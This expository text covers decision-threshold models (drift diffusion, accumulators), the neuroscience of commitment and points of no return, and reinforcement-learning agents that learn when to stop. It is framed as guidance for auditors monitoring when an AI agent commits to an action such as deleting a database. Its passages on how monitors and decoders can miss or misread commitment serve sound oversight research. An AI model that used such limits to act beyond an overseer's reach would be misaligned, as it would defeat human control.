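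Uncertainty about non-decision time also makes a boundary harder to recover. Suppose a response takes 10 units in all. If 3 of those were non-decision time, the agent stopped at the boundary's height after 7 units; if 4 were, it stopped at the height after 6. These heights are the same for a flat boundary, but for a falling one, an error in the non-decision time shifts the whole curve. Fudenberg and colleagues can allow for a constant non-decision time, but they conjecture that a randomly varying one can't be separated from the boundary unless the observer restricts the boundary's shape.

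### When the evidence varies from trial to trial

An agent working on real tasks will not have the same drift rate each time. Suppose its boundaries stay at ±2, but half its problems are easy (v = 1) and half are hard (v = 0.25). Accuracy is 98% on the easy problems and 73% on the hard ones, whatever the response time. Quick responses come mostly from easy problems and slow ones from hard problems, so an observer who can't tell the two kinds of problem apart will find 90% accuracy among responses at time 1, 82% at time 4 and 75% at time 8. Put into the formula for B(t), these figures give a boundary that falls by half between times 1 and 8, although the real boundary is constant. According to *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, one of the main reasons the dominant models have kept their boundaries constant is that variation in drift already accounted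 for slow errors.

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator can each match any pattern of choices and response times exactly if drift rates may vary from trial to trial in any way. In the linear ballistic accumulator, the total for each option rises in a straight line, without noise, at a speed that changes at random between trials.

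In the ballistic model, if the boundary is 2, a response after 4 units of time requires a speed of 0.5, and a response after 1 unit requires a speed of 2. For any times the agent produces, some set of speeds will reproduce them, provided the losing option is always slow enough to lose. If the boundary is 10 instead, multiplying every speed by five gives the same times. The diffusion model can also reproduce any times with either boundary if its noise is so weak that the path is nearly straight.

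Jones and Dzhafarov concluded that these models make testable predictions only because of assumptions that researchers had treated as technical details, such as the assumption that drift rates follow a bell curve. Researchers usually try to fix this by requiring each experimental manipulation to change only the parameter it is meant to change, which is called selective influence. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that this requirement constrains the models only through the assumption that telling people to hurry doesn't change their drift rates, which they consider doubtful. They also translated both models into a third kind, in which the evidence rises the same way on every trial and the threshold varies at random. An auditor could therefore attribute the same variation in behaviour to either the evidence or the threshold.

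A published reply, *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), accepts the theorem but calls it unsurprising, because any model with infinitely flexible parts can fit anything. That is why nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century. The models psychologists use do specify their distributions, and the reply rejects the idea that they succeed because of which distributions were chosen.

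*Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints* (Jones, 2021) then restored most of the restrictions that the theorem had removed. Drift rates had to follow a single-peaked distribution and could not change with instructions to hurry, and in simulations based on real data the noise was as strong as in the standard model. Variation in drift could still closely imitate the starting-point variation that many researchers had considered essential for fitting data.

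The reply is right that data can contradict a fully specified model, and the test by Fudenberg and colleagues is one way to check. This helps less with a new AI agent. Psychologists have decades of experience with how drift rates vary when people watch dots, but nobody has a comparable record for an agent's mixture of trivial and hopeless tasks. An auditor who assumes that the agent's drift rates follow a bell curve is guessing, and the fitted boundary depends on that guess.

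### How well experts do in practice

Ratcliff and Smith (2004), in *A Comparison of Sequential Sampling Models for Two-Choice Reaction Time*, fitted four models to three experiments. The models often made similar predictions, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice, but their predictions differed under some conditions.

A blinded competition gives a better idea of the error rate. Dutilh and colleagues, in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, sent 17 teams 14 data sets from the random-dot task. Each data set compared two conditions, which could differ in the coherence of the dots, the instructions about speed and accuracy, the frequency of the two directions, any combination of these, or nothing. The teams had to infer what differed using only the choices and response times. *Vision for the blind* (Smith and Lilburn, 2020) reports that inferences from the full diffusion model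 were 73% accurate. Most of the errors were false reports of a change in non-decision time, and the best team reached 93% when these were excluded. Some teams looked at the data without fitting a model, and they often did well too.

More worrying for an auditor, the teams also tended to find a change in the quality of the evidence when only the instructions about speed had changed. Smith and Lilburn suspect this is partly due to the dot task, because people need about 400 milliseconds to extract the motion from the display, while the usual models assume that evidence arrives at full strength immediately. When they refitted the data with a model in which evidence builds up gradually, the fit improved and the parameters were more sensible. A wrong assumption about how evidence arrives can therefore distort the estimates of other parameters, even in a task that thousands of people have performed.

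### Do people's boundaries fall?

A falling boundary can be the best policy when difficulty varies or there is a deadline, but people don't necessarily use one. In *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) made the first large comparison of fixed and falling boundaries, using data from humans and other primates in three kinds of task. Overall, the evidence favoured fixed boundaries. They also noted that support for falling boundaries had come from a narrow range of tasks, while the standard model had succeeded in dozens. The traffic studies that Bontje and colleagues reviewed had mixed results on whether a falling boundary improves the fit.

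In a more radical alternative called urgency gating, the decision maker multiplies the latest evidence by a signal that grows with time, without accumulating any evidence. Its supporters claimed to have proved that it is mathematically identical to accumulation in standard experiments, and argued that the long success of accumulation models was therefore no evidence against it. *Discriminating evidence accumulation from urgency signals in speeded decision making* shows that the proof is wrong and that the two models can be separated perfectly in realistic simulated experiments. It also examines two real data sets and finds that accumulation explains one better and urgency gating the other. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, later found clearer support for accumulation, with little decay of earlier evidence.

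It seems likely that the shape of a person's decision boundary depends on the task, and that people adjust their boundaries when they have a reason to. If so, an auditor can't infer the shape of an agent's boundary from human studies, and would have to establish it separately for each kind of task.

### A threshold effect that reversed

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026), show how badly threshold estimates can go wrong. They reanalysed a 2020 experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people each made 160 choices between two pairs of abstract images. Participants had learned that each image was worth between €0.10 and €0.80. They received the value of one image picked at random from the pair they chose, or nothing if they took longer than 750 milliseconds. Vassena and colleagues had concluded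 that people lowered their thresholds on hard choices, where the two pairs had similar values, to be sure of answering in time.

With a similar model, Ritz and colleagues found the same effect, with a 98% posterior probability that thresholds were lower on hard choices. But the model predicted far more very slow responses than people made, so this result may not be conclusive.

They then corrected three assumptions. First, the original model gave both images in a pair equal weight, but people gave the better one about five times as much. The experiment had been designed to keep difficulty separate from the total value on offer, but with the real weights the two were correlated. Second, they let total value affect the threshold. Third, they let the boundary fall during each trial, as one might expect with a deadline. On a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, the falling boundary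 improved the score by about 1,200 points, compared with roughly 100 for each of the other changes. In the best model, the effect of difficulty reversed, and harder choices went with higher thresholds, with a probability of 96% or 97% depending on which image in the pair defined the difficulty.

The reversal occurs because evidence builds up slowly on hard choices, so the total meets a falling boundary later, when the boundary is lower. A model with a fixed boundary can represent this only by giving hard choices a lower boundary from the start.

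In the corrected model, the threshold still appeared lower when the total value was higher. Ritz and colleagues therefore fitted Usher and McClelland's leaky accumulator, with a boundary that fell in the same way on every trial. In this model, higher values push both accumulated totals up faster, so choices are quicker without any change in the threshold. The accumulator fitted the group's behaviour better than the best DDM. They then simulated about 10,000 choices from it and fitted DDMs to the results. The fitted DDMs had lower thresholds for high-value choices, and the fixed-boundary version also had lower thresholds for hard ones, even though the simulated agent did not adjust its threshold for value or difficulty.

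The best DDM had already passed the usual check, parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate data from a model and confirm that fitting the model to those data returns the original values. That check assumes the model is right, so it cannot detect this kind of mistake. Ritz and colleagues also found that their method for choosing between models was biased toward falling boundaries even when the data came from fixed ones, although the bias was about a tenth of the difference they saw in people.

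### Experiments that separate the accounts

An auditor has one great advantage over someone reanalysing old data, which is being able to change the agent's situation and see what happens.

Payoffs are the simplest thing to change. Raising the penalty for every error while keeping the evidence the same should raise the boundary but leave the drift rate unchanged. Making one option more rewarding than the other should move the starting point. Smith and Lilburn set out predictions of this sort, but they also cite six studies in which telling people to hurry lowered their estimated drift rates. If an agent's estimated drift rate changes along with the penalty, the auditor should doubt the model before drawing any conclusion about caution.

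Deadlines can help distinguish a falling boundary from a mixture of easy and hard problems. In the mixture described earlier, responses at time 4 are 82% accurate whatever the deadline. If a tighter deadline lowers accuracy at time 4 on the same problems, either the boundary has fallen or the agent is using the evidence less well. In people, deadlines tend to make the fitted boundary fall faster, while instructions to hurry tend to lower it from the start.

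Short pulses of evidence can be used to test whether the agent accumulates evidence. A pulse that adds 1 to the total of a perfect accumulator still contributes 1 four units of time later. In a leaky accumulator that loses evidence at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, its contribution falls to 0.14 by then. In an agent that responds only to momentary evidence, the pulse has no effect once it has passed.

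With a software agent, the auditor can write all of the evidence. Suppose each log entry counts equally for or against deleting a database, and the agent deletes it after four entries in a row for deletion. The auditor then resets the agent and shows it a mixed sequence. If the agent waits until there are 12 entries for deletion and 8 against, it has acted at the same lead of 4, as expected with a fixed boundary. If it acts at 11 for and 9 against, its boundary has fallen to 2. Hidden differences in difficulty can't explain this drop, because the auditor chose every entry. But the agent may not weigh the entries as the auditor intended, so the auditor should also vary their order and strength.

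Before believing a fitted threshold, an auditor should ask for the full distribution of response times in every condition, because the skew in those times was the first sign of a problem in the 2020 experiment. They should also ask for the analysis that Ritz and colleagues ran last, which simulates agents that lack the claimed threshold effect, fits the model to them, and checks whether the effect appears anyway. The fitted boundary should also predict behaviour under a penalty or deadline that was not used in the fit.

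Consistency across problems is another demanding check. Under Fudenberg and colleagues' conditions for choices based on value, an agent whose drift rate is 0.3 for option A over B and 0.2 for B over C must have a drift rate of 0.5 for A over C, and its boundary must be the same for all three pairs.

A model can predict an agent's choices well without determining the height of its boundary. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) estimated people's preferences from 100 choices each and predicted 40 more with an average error rate of 6%. Its method relies on the ratio of the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, to the average response time. In a DDM with constant boundaries and unit noise, this ratio is v/B, the drift rate divided by the boundary height, which stays the same if both double.

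Some researchers have concluded that behavioural data alone are not enough. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prior-informed perceptual decision-making in humans*, Kelly, Corbett and O'Connell used recordings of brain activity to constrain a model with separate evidence, urgency and delay components. They found that people adjusted all three components in different ways when time pressure and prior odds changed, which simplified models based only on behaviour had struggled to establish.

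## What commitment means, and how it has been detected in brains

To identify when a decision ends in brain recordings like those of Kelly and colleagues, researchers need a definition of commitment that doesn't assume the drift-diffusion model (DDM) is right. Commitment is the state in which further evidence no longer changes what the decision maker will do. In the DDM, this state begins when the decision variable X reaches a boundary, but the definition also covers systems that have no boundary or running total of evidence.

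### Leaning, confidence, predictability and commitment

Take an observer with a drift rate of 0.5, unit noise and boundaries at ±2, and suppose that X has reached +1. The log-odds are 2vX = 1, so the observer leans toward the upper option with 73% confidence. An onlooker who knows that the evidence favours the upper option can predict that choice with 97% accuracy. But the observer is not committed, because if the evidence reversed now and the drift became −0.5, the chance of the upper choice would fall to 36%.

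In other cases, too, one of these properties can be present without another. An observer can sensibly commit at 55% confidence when a deadline arrives or a problem looks hopeless. An agent can be 99.9% sure that a database is safe to delete and still wait for a person's approval. And someone who knows that the next display will be very easy can predict the observer's choice before the first dot appears, when the observer doesn't yet lean toward any option.

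Brain activity can favor one option before an animal commits to it. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, researchers trained a decoder, a program that predicts the choice from neural activity, on trials that offered two monkeys only one viable target. They then applied it to free choices. Usually the activity matched one target throughout, but sometimes it switched from one to the other, and sometimes no clear plan formed for a while. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* (Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues, 2022) reports similar reversals in rats' frontal cortex during a task designed to make the animals change their minds. So even when a decoder correctly identifies which option is ahead, the choice may still change.

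### Reversals in mid-movement

People sometimes change their minds after they start to act, so the start of an action does not prove commitment. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) tested three people on the random-dot task, using a handle that they moved to a left or right target. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so participants saw nothing new while they moved. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it set off toward one target and then curved to the other. Most of these reversals corrected an error, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

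The evidence that led to the reversals was still travelling through the nervous system when participants made their initial choice. Resulaj and colleagues estimated a non-decision time of 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last few hundred milliseconds of the display reached the decision process too late to affect that choice. They checked this using the random fluctuations in the dots' motion. Early fluctuations tended to favour the initial choice, and late ones were largely unrelated to it. But on trials with a reversal, the late fluctuations favoured the final choice. This counts against the idea that participants were just reconsidering old evidence or correcting a mistaken hand movement.

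In the model that Resulaj and colleagues fitted, the hand starts to move when X reaches a boundary, and the evidence still in transit continues to accumulate. The choice reverses if X reaches a second boundary before a deadline. For all three participants, this required X to move back by between B and 2B. With the numbers above, an observer who started moving at X = +2 had odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of the chosen target, and would turn around only when X had fallen to between 0 and −2. The odds would then be between even and 7.4 to 1 against. Choosing by the sign of X after all the evidence had arrived would have produced more reversals than people made.

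The first boundary therefore committed participants to setting off toward one target, but not to arriving there. Resulaj and colleagues point out that a rapid eye movement can't be redirected partway through, so a change of mind comes too late to alter it. Commitment has to be defined for a particular action, which an auditor needs to specify. An agent may still be able to abandon a deletion command it has started writing, but may not be able to once it has sent the command.

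### The last moment to cancel

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) looked for the point of no return, the last moment when a person can cancel a movement they are about to make. They used the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can start more than a second before a voluntary movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes their experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten participants pressed a floor button whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed it while a light on the screen was green and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier on each person's brain signals and used it to turn the light red as the person was preparing to move.

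With random stop signals, participants beat the computer on about two thirds of trials, compared with about a third once the classifier controlled the light. On roughly 20% of trials they pressed the button despite the red light, and on another 15% they began to move but stopped before pressing it. On the remaining trials they didn't move at all, either because they had cancelled early or because the classifier had raised a false alarm. A second brain signal associated with movement preparation suggested that participants had in fact cancelled a movement on at least some of these trials.

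Participants rarely moved if the light turned red more than 200 milliseconds before their muscles would have become active. With less warning they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes still avoid pressing the button. So there were two points of no return, one for the first muscle activity and a later one for the press. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports a similar result for people who responded to a cue and then tried to stop. In 53% of successful stops, their muscles had already begun to respond.

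Estimates of the point of no return vary, and *Probing for Intentions* cites another study that put it at 130 milliseconds before the action. Any such figure includes the time a stop signal takes to work, which was about 216 milliseconds in the action-stopping study. A signal can fail because the brain can no longer change course, or because the brain could have changed course but the signal arrived too late, and the timing alone doesn't distinguish these cases. An overseer would face both limits. A warning that takes two seconds to reach an agent has to be sent at least two seconds before the agent's own point of no return.

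The transition was also gradual. According to the Berlin review, the point of no return is likely to vary from trial to trial, and it might be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed. The review warns against using these predictions to trigger critical actions early, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

### A common firing level before the choice

When a monkey judges which way dots are moving, neurons in its lateral intraparietal area reach a common firing rate just before it chooses. This is the classic evidence for a threshold in the brain. The neurons' firing also climbs faster when the dots' motion is more coherent. Given both findings, the firing rate looks very much like a decision variable rising to a boundary.

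In the simplest version of the model, favouring speed over accuracy lowers the boundary, so the firing rate just before the choice should also be lower. *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2024) cites recordings by Hanks and colleagues (2014) that don't fit this prediction. Activity built up faster when the instructions favoured speed, but it converged on a common firing rate immediately before the choice under both sets of instructions. A stronger urgency signal under time pressure could explain this. If so, researchers could tell from the common rate that a decision had ended, but not how much evidence it rested on.

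A common level also does not show where the stopping rule operates. Neuroscientists have long suspected that another area, further along the path to the eye muscles, ends the decision when it detects that parietal activity is high enough. To study this, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues recorded 80 to 250 parietal neurons at a time, along with neurons in the superior colliculus, one of the main areas that receive their output.

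Changing brain activity gives stronger evidence of its role in a decision than recording it does. Rogers, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, electrically stimulated this small structure deep in the brain and changed both choices and response times. Part of the effect looked like a shift in the decision boundaries, but the stimulation also affected evidence accumulation and processes unrelated to perception.

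### Ending trials at a decoded level

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) built something closer to the monitor an overseer would want. They recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys doing the dot task, using up to 192 electrodes. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder converted the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity into the log-odds that the monkey would choose right over left. Log-odds of 3 correspond to a 95% chance of a rightward choice.

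In the first experiment, the computer removed the dots as soon as this number reached a preset level, between 0.5 and 5 in either direction, and the monkey had to answer at once. Over 5,876 trials, the decoder's probabilities were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. A model that used only the motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's, and adding the decoded value raised its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

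This is an impressive demonstration of live prediction, but the researchers chose the boundary. The monkeys answered because the dots disappeared, and might otherwise have kept deliberating. Peixoto and colleagues also caution that their number includes every signal that predicts the choice, so it isn't a pure measure of accumulated evidence.

Their second experiment stopped the display after the decoded value had changed sign and stayed on the other side. It detected 2,712 apparent changes of mind. These were more common when the motion was weak, more often corrected an error than caused one, and tended to happen early, as previous behavioural work had found. In one monkey, the decoder's probabilities were off by 9.3 points after such a reversal, compared with 1.7 points otherwise, so the same decoded value could correspond to different probabilities of a choice depending on the activity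 that preceded it.

The third experiment tested commitment more directly. When the decoded value reached a set level between 1 and 4, the computer added a faint 200-millisecond pulse of leftward or rightward motion. Over about 39,000 trials, the pulses slightly shifted the monkeys' choices. They had less effect when the decoded value was already high and, separately, when they came later in the trial. Peixoto and colleagues conclude that the monkeys had decision boundaries that fell with time.

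Even without a boundary, pulses would affect choices somewhat less when the decoded value was high. Adding 0.1 to a decoded value of 0 raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 52.5%, but adding it to a value of 4 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 98.4%. The neural measurements are stronger evidence of a boundary, because the pulses also moved the decoded value itself less when it was high. But these measurements are averages, so a halved effect could mean that every pulse had half its usual effect, or that half the pulses had their full effect and the rest had none because the monkey had already committed.

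### When clicks stop affecting a rat's choice

To separate those possibilities, researchers need to estimate when commitment happened on each trial. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports such estimates for 12 rats. Each rat heard clicks from its left and right, at a combined rate of 40 per second, and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The sound lasted between 0.2 and 1 second. The rat had to keep its nose in a central port until the sound ended, so if it decided earlier, its behaviour wouldn't reveal when.

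Luo and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons at once in frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions. They first fitted a flexible neural network to the spikes and click times, without assuming a diffusion process. The fitted network showed two phases. Early on, the clicks drove most of the change in neural activity, pushing it in one direction. Later, the clicks had little influence, and the activity evolved mostly under its own dynamics, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the earlier one.

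They then built a simpler model, in which a decision variable follows the DDM and each neuron responds to it with one weight before the variable reaches a boundary and another afterwards. They used it to calculate the probability that the variable had reached a boundary by each moment, and marked commitment when that probability exceeded 80%. They found such a moment in about 35% of trials. Its timing varied widely from trial to trial, and it sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved.

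If these moments are real commitments, later clicks should not affect the choice. To check, Luo and colleagues used 9,397 trials in which the sound played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the estimated moment. Clicks affected the choice before that moment, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero after it. When the researchers instead aligned the trials to the start of the sound, the influence followed a smooth curve, because the drop came at a different time on each trial.

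This is the strongest evidence yet that commitment can be an identifiable event inside a brain, separate from the movement that follows. Commitment is also distinct from preparing to move, since rats often begin preparing one response before the sound starts because earlier trials have biased them.

However, Luo and colleagues found these moments after the fact, using the click times, the spikes and the rat's eventual choice. An overseer trying to prevent an action wouldn't yet know the choice. The method may also be somewhat circular, because the model assumes that clicks after the boundary have no effect and then places the boundary partly using clicks and choices. Circularity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the neural data made the estimates far more precise than clicks and choices alone could. A cleaner experiment would detect commitment in real time and then play unexpected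 clicks, much as Peixoto and colleagues did with pulses of motion.

The method also found no commitment in nearly two thirds of trials. Rats were less accurate on these trials, as the model predicts if noise opposed the evidence and kept X from reaching the boundary. So when a monitor detects no commitment, the animal may be undecided, or the monitor may have missed the event.

### Ramps and steps

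Firing rates averaged over many trials can look like gradual accumulation even when the rate on each trial changes in a single jump. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second on every trial, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 800 milliseconds into the trial. Halfway through this period, the neuron has jumped on half the trials, so its average rate is 25. Over the whole period, the average climbs in a straight line from 10 to 40, although the rate never climbs gradually on any trial. If the jumps are later and more variable on harder trials, the average for those trials climbs more slowly, as the DDM would predict.

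Single trials should show whether a neuron's firing rate steps or ramps, but the spikes are so sparse that it is hard to tell. In a 50-millisecond window, the neuron fires an average of 0.5 spikes before the step and 2 after it, and both counts vary considerably by chance. Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that individual parietal neurons step, which started a long dispute. A 2019 analysis by some of the same researchers found a role for both stepping and ramping.

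Luo and colleagues' model can account for both ramping and stepping. A neuron that responds equally to the decision variable before and after commitment will ramp up to a level. One that responds mainly after commitment will appear to step, and one that responds mainly before it will ramp up and then decline. The sessions with the most reliable estimates had 1,116 neurons of the first kind, 414 of the second and 1,529 of the third. All three patterns can come from one decision process, so a step in a single neuron is not evidence against accumulation elsewhere.

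The choice of signal is therefore critical for a monitor. Half of those neurons became less informative about the choice at commitment, so an alarm triggered when their activity peaks and stays high would be set for the wrong pattern. A neuron whose activity jumps in a single step might mark commitment clearly but give no advance warning. If the whole system steps, as some reasoning models may do when they settle on an answer, a monitor would have no gradual approach to track.

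### Build-ups that appear only in hindsight

Researchers often line up their recordings on the moment of action and average backwards. This can create an apparent build-up from pure noise. Consider a leaky accumulator with no drift at all, which wanders around zero and triggers an action whenever it happens to reach B. If it leaks at rate k, its average value at a time τ before it stands at B is

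B exp(−kτ).

The formula is approximate if the researcher uses only the first time the signal reaches B. With k = 2 per second, the average is 14% of B one second before the action, 37% half a second before, and 82% a tenth of a second before. No decision to act had been made when this one-second climb began, although it looks deliberate on the graph. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential arises largely in this way.

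Followed forward in time, however, an accumulator at 37% of B will on average have fallen to 14% half a second later. It seemed to be heading for B only because the researcher had selected the occasions that ended there. To test whether a signal warns of an action, a researcher must collect every occasion on which it reached a given level, including those when no action followed. A live system such as Schultze-Kraft's classifier has to do this, so its results include false alarms.

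It is also unclear how far the readiness potential extends beyond arbitrary movements, like pressing a button at whim. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which it seems to be absent when people make more deliberate choices, which are closer to the choices an overseer would worry about.

### A test for commitment

All these cases lead to the same operational test: after commitment, new evidence has no effect on the action. More exactly, let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, and let e and e′ be any two continuations of the evidence. The agent is committed if

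P(action | h, then e) = P(action | h, then e′).

An auditor who can reset a software agent can rerun the same trial, adding contrary evidence at different steps, to find the point after which that evidence no longer affects what the agent does. Neuroscientists can only approximate this comparison, because an animal can't go through the same trial twice.

If new evidence doesn't change an agent's action, this suggests commitment only if the same evidence would have changed the action earlier. Otherwise, an agent that ignores all evidence would seem committed from the start. The evidence must also be strong, since an agent may continue despite a weak hint but stop at a clear contradiction, and it must arrive in time for the agent to process it. If the action stays the same in all of 20 runs, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the evidence would change it at most about 14%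 of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no change.

Finally, the auditor has to decide what counts as evidence. Luo and colleagues tested whether rats still responded to clicks, while Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people still responded to a stop signal. An agent might disregard another log entry showing that a database is in use but still obey an operator's order not to delete it. The auditor should measure when the agent stops responding to each, because if it stops responding to log entries first, then for a time only a direct order can prevent the deletion.

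## Agents that learn when to act: built-in thresholds and learned stopping rules

Developers can build a decision threshold into a software agent, or reward the agent for good outcomes and let training determine when it acts. An agent trained the second way may contain no threshold, even if its choices and response times fit a DDM. Two small agents, from 2018 and 2024, illustrate these designs. Both learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards.

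### A threshold built into the agent

Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, argued that standard reinforcement learning biases agents toward acting at every step, however unsure they are. They replaced the last layer of the network, which normally picks the action, with an accumulator module. At each step, the module adds the new evidence to a separate total νᵢ for each possible action i. It then uses a function called softmax to convert the totals into shares that add up to 1:

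ρᵢ = exp(νᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(νⱼ)

If one share exceeds a threshold τ, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it waits, so doing nothing is the default.

The test was a guessing game in which the computer picked a hidden digit from 0 to 9 and showed the agent one digit per step. At noise level ε, the digit shown was the hidden one with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise one of the other nine at random. The agent could guess or ask for another digit. It earned 30 points for a correct guess, minus one for each extra step, and lost 30 points for a wrong guess or for not guessing within 30 steps.

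In the simplest version, the totals count how often each digit has appeared. Suppose 7 has appeared three times and 2 once. The share for 7 is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 8), or 65%. The true probability that 7 is the hidden digit is 94% at a noise level of 0.6 and 53% at a noise level of 0.8, because each appearance should add 1.8 to the log-odds in the first case and 0.8 in the second, rather than 1. As with any total of raw evidence, an overseer who could read ρ would still need to know the noise level to interpret it.

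Agarwal and colleagues compared the module with a recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries activations from one step to the next. The recurrent agent had an eleventh action, which was to wait. Each agent trained on 50,000 games. The table gives the average reward at each noise level, and its first row shows the best reward found in a search over fixed thresholds.

| Agent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
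|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Module, learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Module, learned threshold and evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Recurrent network | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the recurrent network, because both agents saw the digits in binary code and had to learn what they were evidence for. At a noise level of 0.6, the module scored far higher. Guessing at random on the first step earns −24 on average, so the recurrent network had learned almost nothing. But at 0.8 the jointly trained module did badly too. It would have earned −18 by always naming the first digit it saw.

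The recurrent network may have learned to wait but not to stop. It scored −30, and since even random guesses are right one time in ten, it probably let the time run out in nearly every game. Agarwal and colleagues instead thought that it had failed because waiting is hard to learn. The network would have to wait on seeing a 7 early in the game and guess on seeing the same 7 later, and they expected it to struggle with such a sudden change.

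Later recurrent networks learned to do both without a module. Li and colleagues trained one on a two-option task with the same training algorithm, a newer type of recurrent layer and 10 million trials, 200 times as many as in 2018. It chose correctly 96% of the time when the penalty for each sample was small. The 2018 result therefore shows only that one small network failed to learn this in a short training run, and developers don't need an accumulator module for an agent to wait for evidence. The module's remaining advantage is that its threshold is a single number in a known place.

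### A learner that compares nothing with a boundary

In *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a simulated random-dot task with three actions: left, right and wait. The reward is +20 for a correct choice, −50 for a wrong one and −1 for each wait. The agent uses a table rather than a neural network. For each state s and action a, the table has an entry Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward from taking a in s.

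The state s is a whole number that starts at 0. After each wait, the simulation adds a noisy sample of the motion to s and rounds the result. The samples have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.4 times the coherence, which is positive for rightward motion. In this main version, the designers programmed the accumulation and the agent learns only when to stop, although Esmaily and colleagues present their model as working without a boundary or accumulation.

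After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum term is the value of the best action in the next state. It is omitted after a left or right choice because that choice ends the trial. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(50 Q), so it nearly always picks the one with the highest Q value.

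All entries start at zero, so at first the agent acts at random and ends two thirds of its trials immediately. One wrong choice moves an entry from zero to −5, one correct choice to +2, and one wait to −0.1. In state 0 the agent has no evidence, so a guess is worth −15, the average of 20 and −50. Waiting forever is worth −10, because the factor of 0.9 shrinks later penalties. Waiting is therefore better than guessing in state 0, even before the agent has found a good place to stop.

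The agent then reaches the neighbouring states, where guesses are only a little better than chance, and learns to wait in many of those too. Unlucky errors widen the range of states where it waits. An error lowers an entry of 10 by 6 points, while a correct choice raises it by only 1, and once the entry for "right" falls below the entry for "wait", the agent hardly ever tries "right" in that state again. Far enough to the right, though, errors are so rare that the entry for "right" climbs toward 20. Waiting one more step before a certain success is worth at most −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, so the agent stops. By the end of training it stops mostly near +20 and −20.

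With boundaries at ±20, the DDM formulas predict 74% accuracy in about 370 steps at 6.4% coherence, and almost perfect accuracy in about 98 steps at 51.2%. The trained agent's accuracy and response times matched these predictions well. It also adapted to rewards and penalties as people do. A larger penalty for errors, relative to the reward, moved the stopping states outward, and a larger penalty for waiting made the agent faster and less accurate. A psychologist who fitted a DDM to this agent would find a boundary of about 20, although the agent never compares its total with 20 or any other number.

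The stopping states do not always maximise expected reward. With a high learning rate (0.1), they moved out past the best point, and the agent took longer without becoming much more accurate. With a learning rate of 0.01, they came close to that point for some payoffs.

An agent can learn when to stop without keeping a running total of the evidence. Esmaily and colleagues also tested a version whose state is just the latest sample. With the original settings it performed near chance, because single samples rarely moved the state far from zero. When they strengthened the motion signal about twelvefold, it reproduced the usual accuracy and time curves, though it was slower and somewhat less accurate than the accumulating version.

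### Threshold mechanism, stopping region and stopping hazard

Both agents have a stopping region, the set of internal states in which an agent acts instead of waiting. In the module, a threshold mechanism defines this region by computing one quantity and comparing it with a stored number. In the wait-action agent, the region is the set of states where the entry for left or right is higher than the entry for waiting.

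A developer can make the module more cautious by raising τ, but would have to rewrite the entries for many states to make the wait-action agent more cautious, or retrain it with a larger penalty.

The difference also matters in unfamiliar situations. The wait-action agent's entries stay at zero for any state it never visited during training. If one very strong piece of evidence raised its total from 5 to 60, it would probably choose at random between left, right and wait. An agent with a built-in threshold at 20 would choose right every time. An overseer who had watched the wait-action agent only in ordinary trials, and concluded that it always goes right above 20, would be wrong in the cases where the evidence was strongest.

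A stopping region sometimes reduces to a limit on one number, such as the log-odds in Wald's sequential test. If the task's difficulty is unknown or there is a deadline, that limit also depends on elapsed time.

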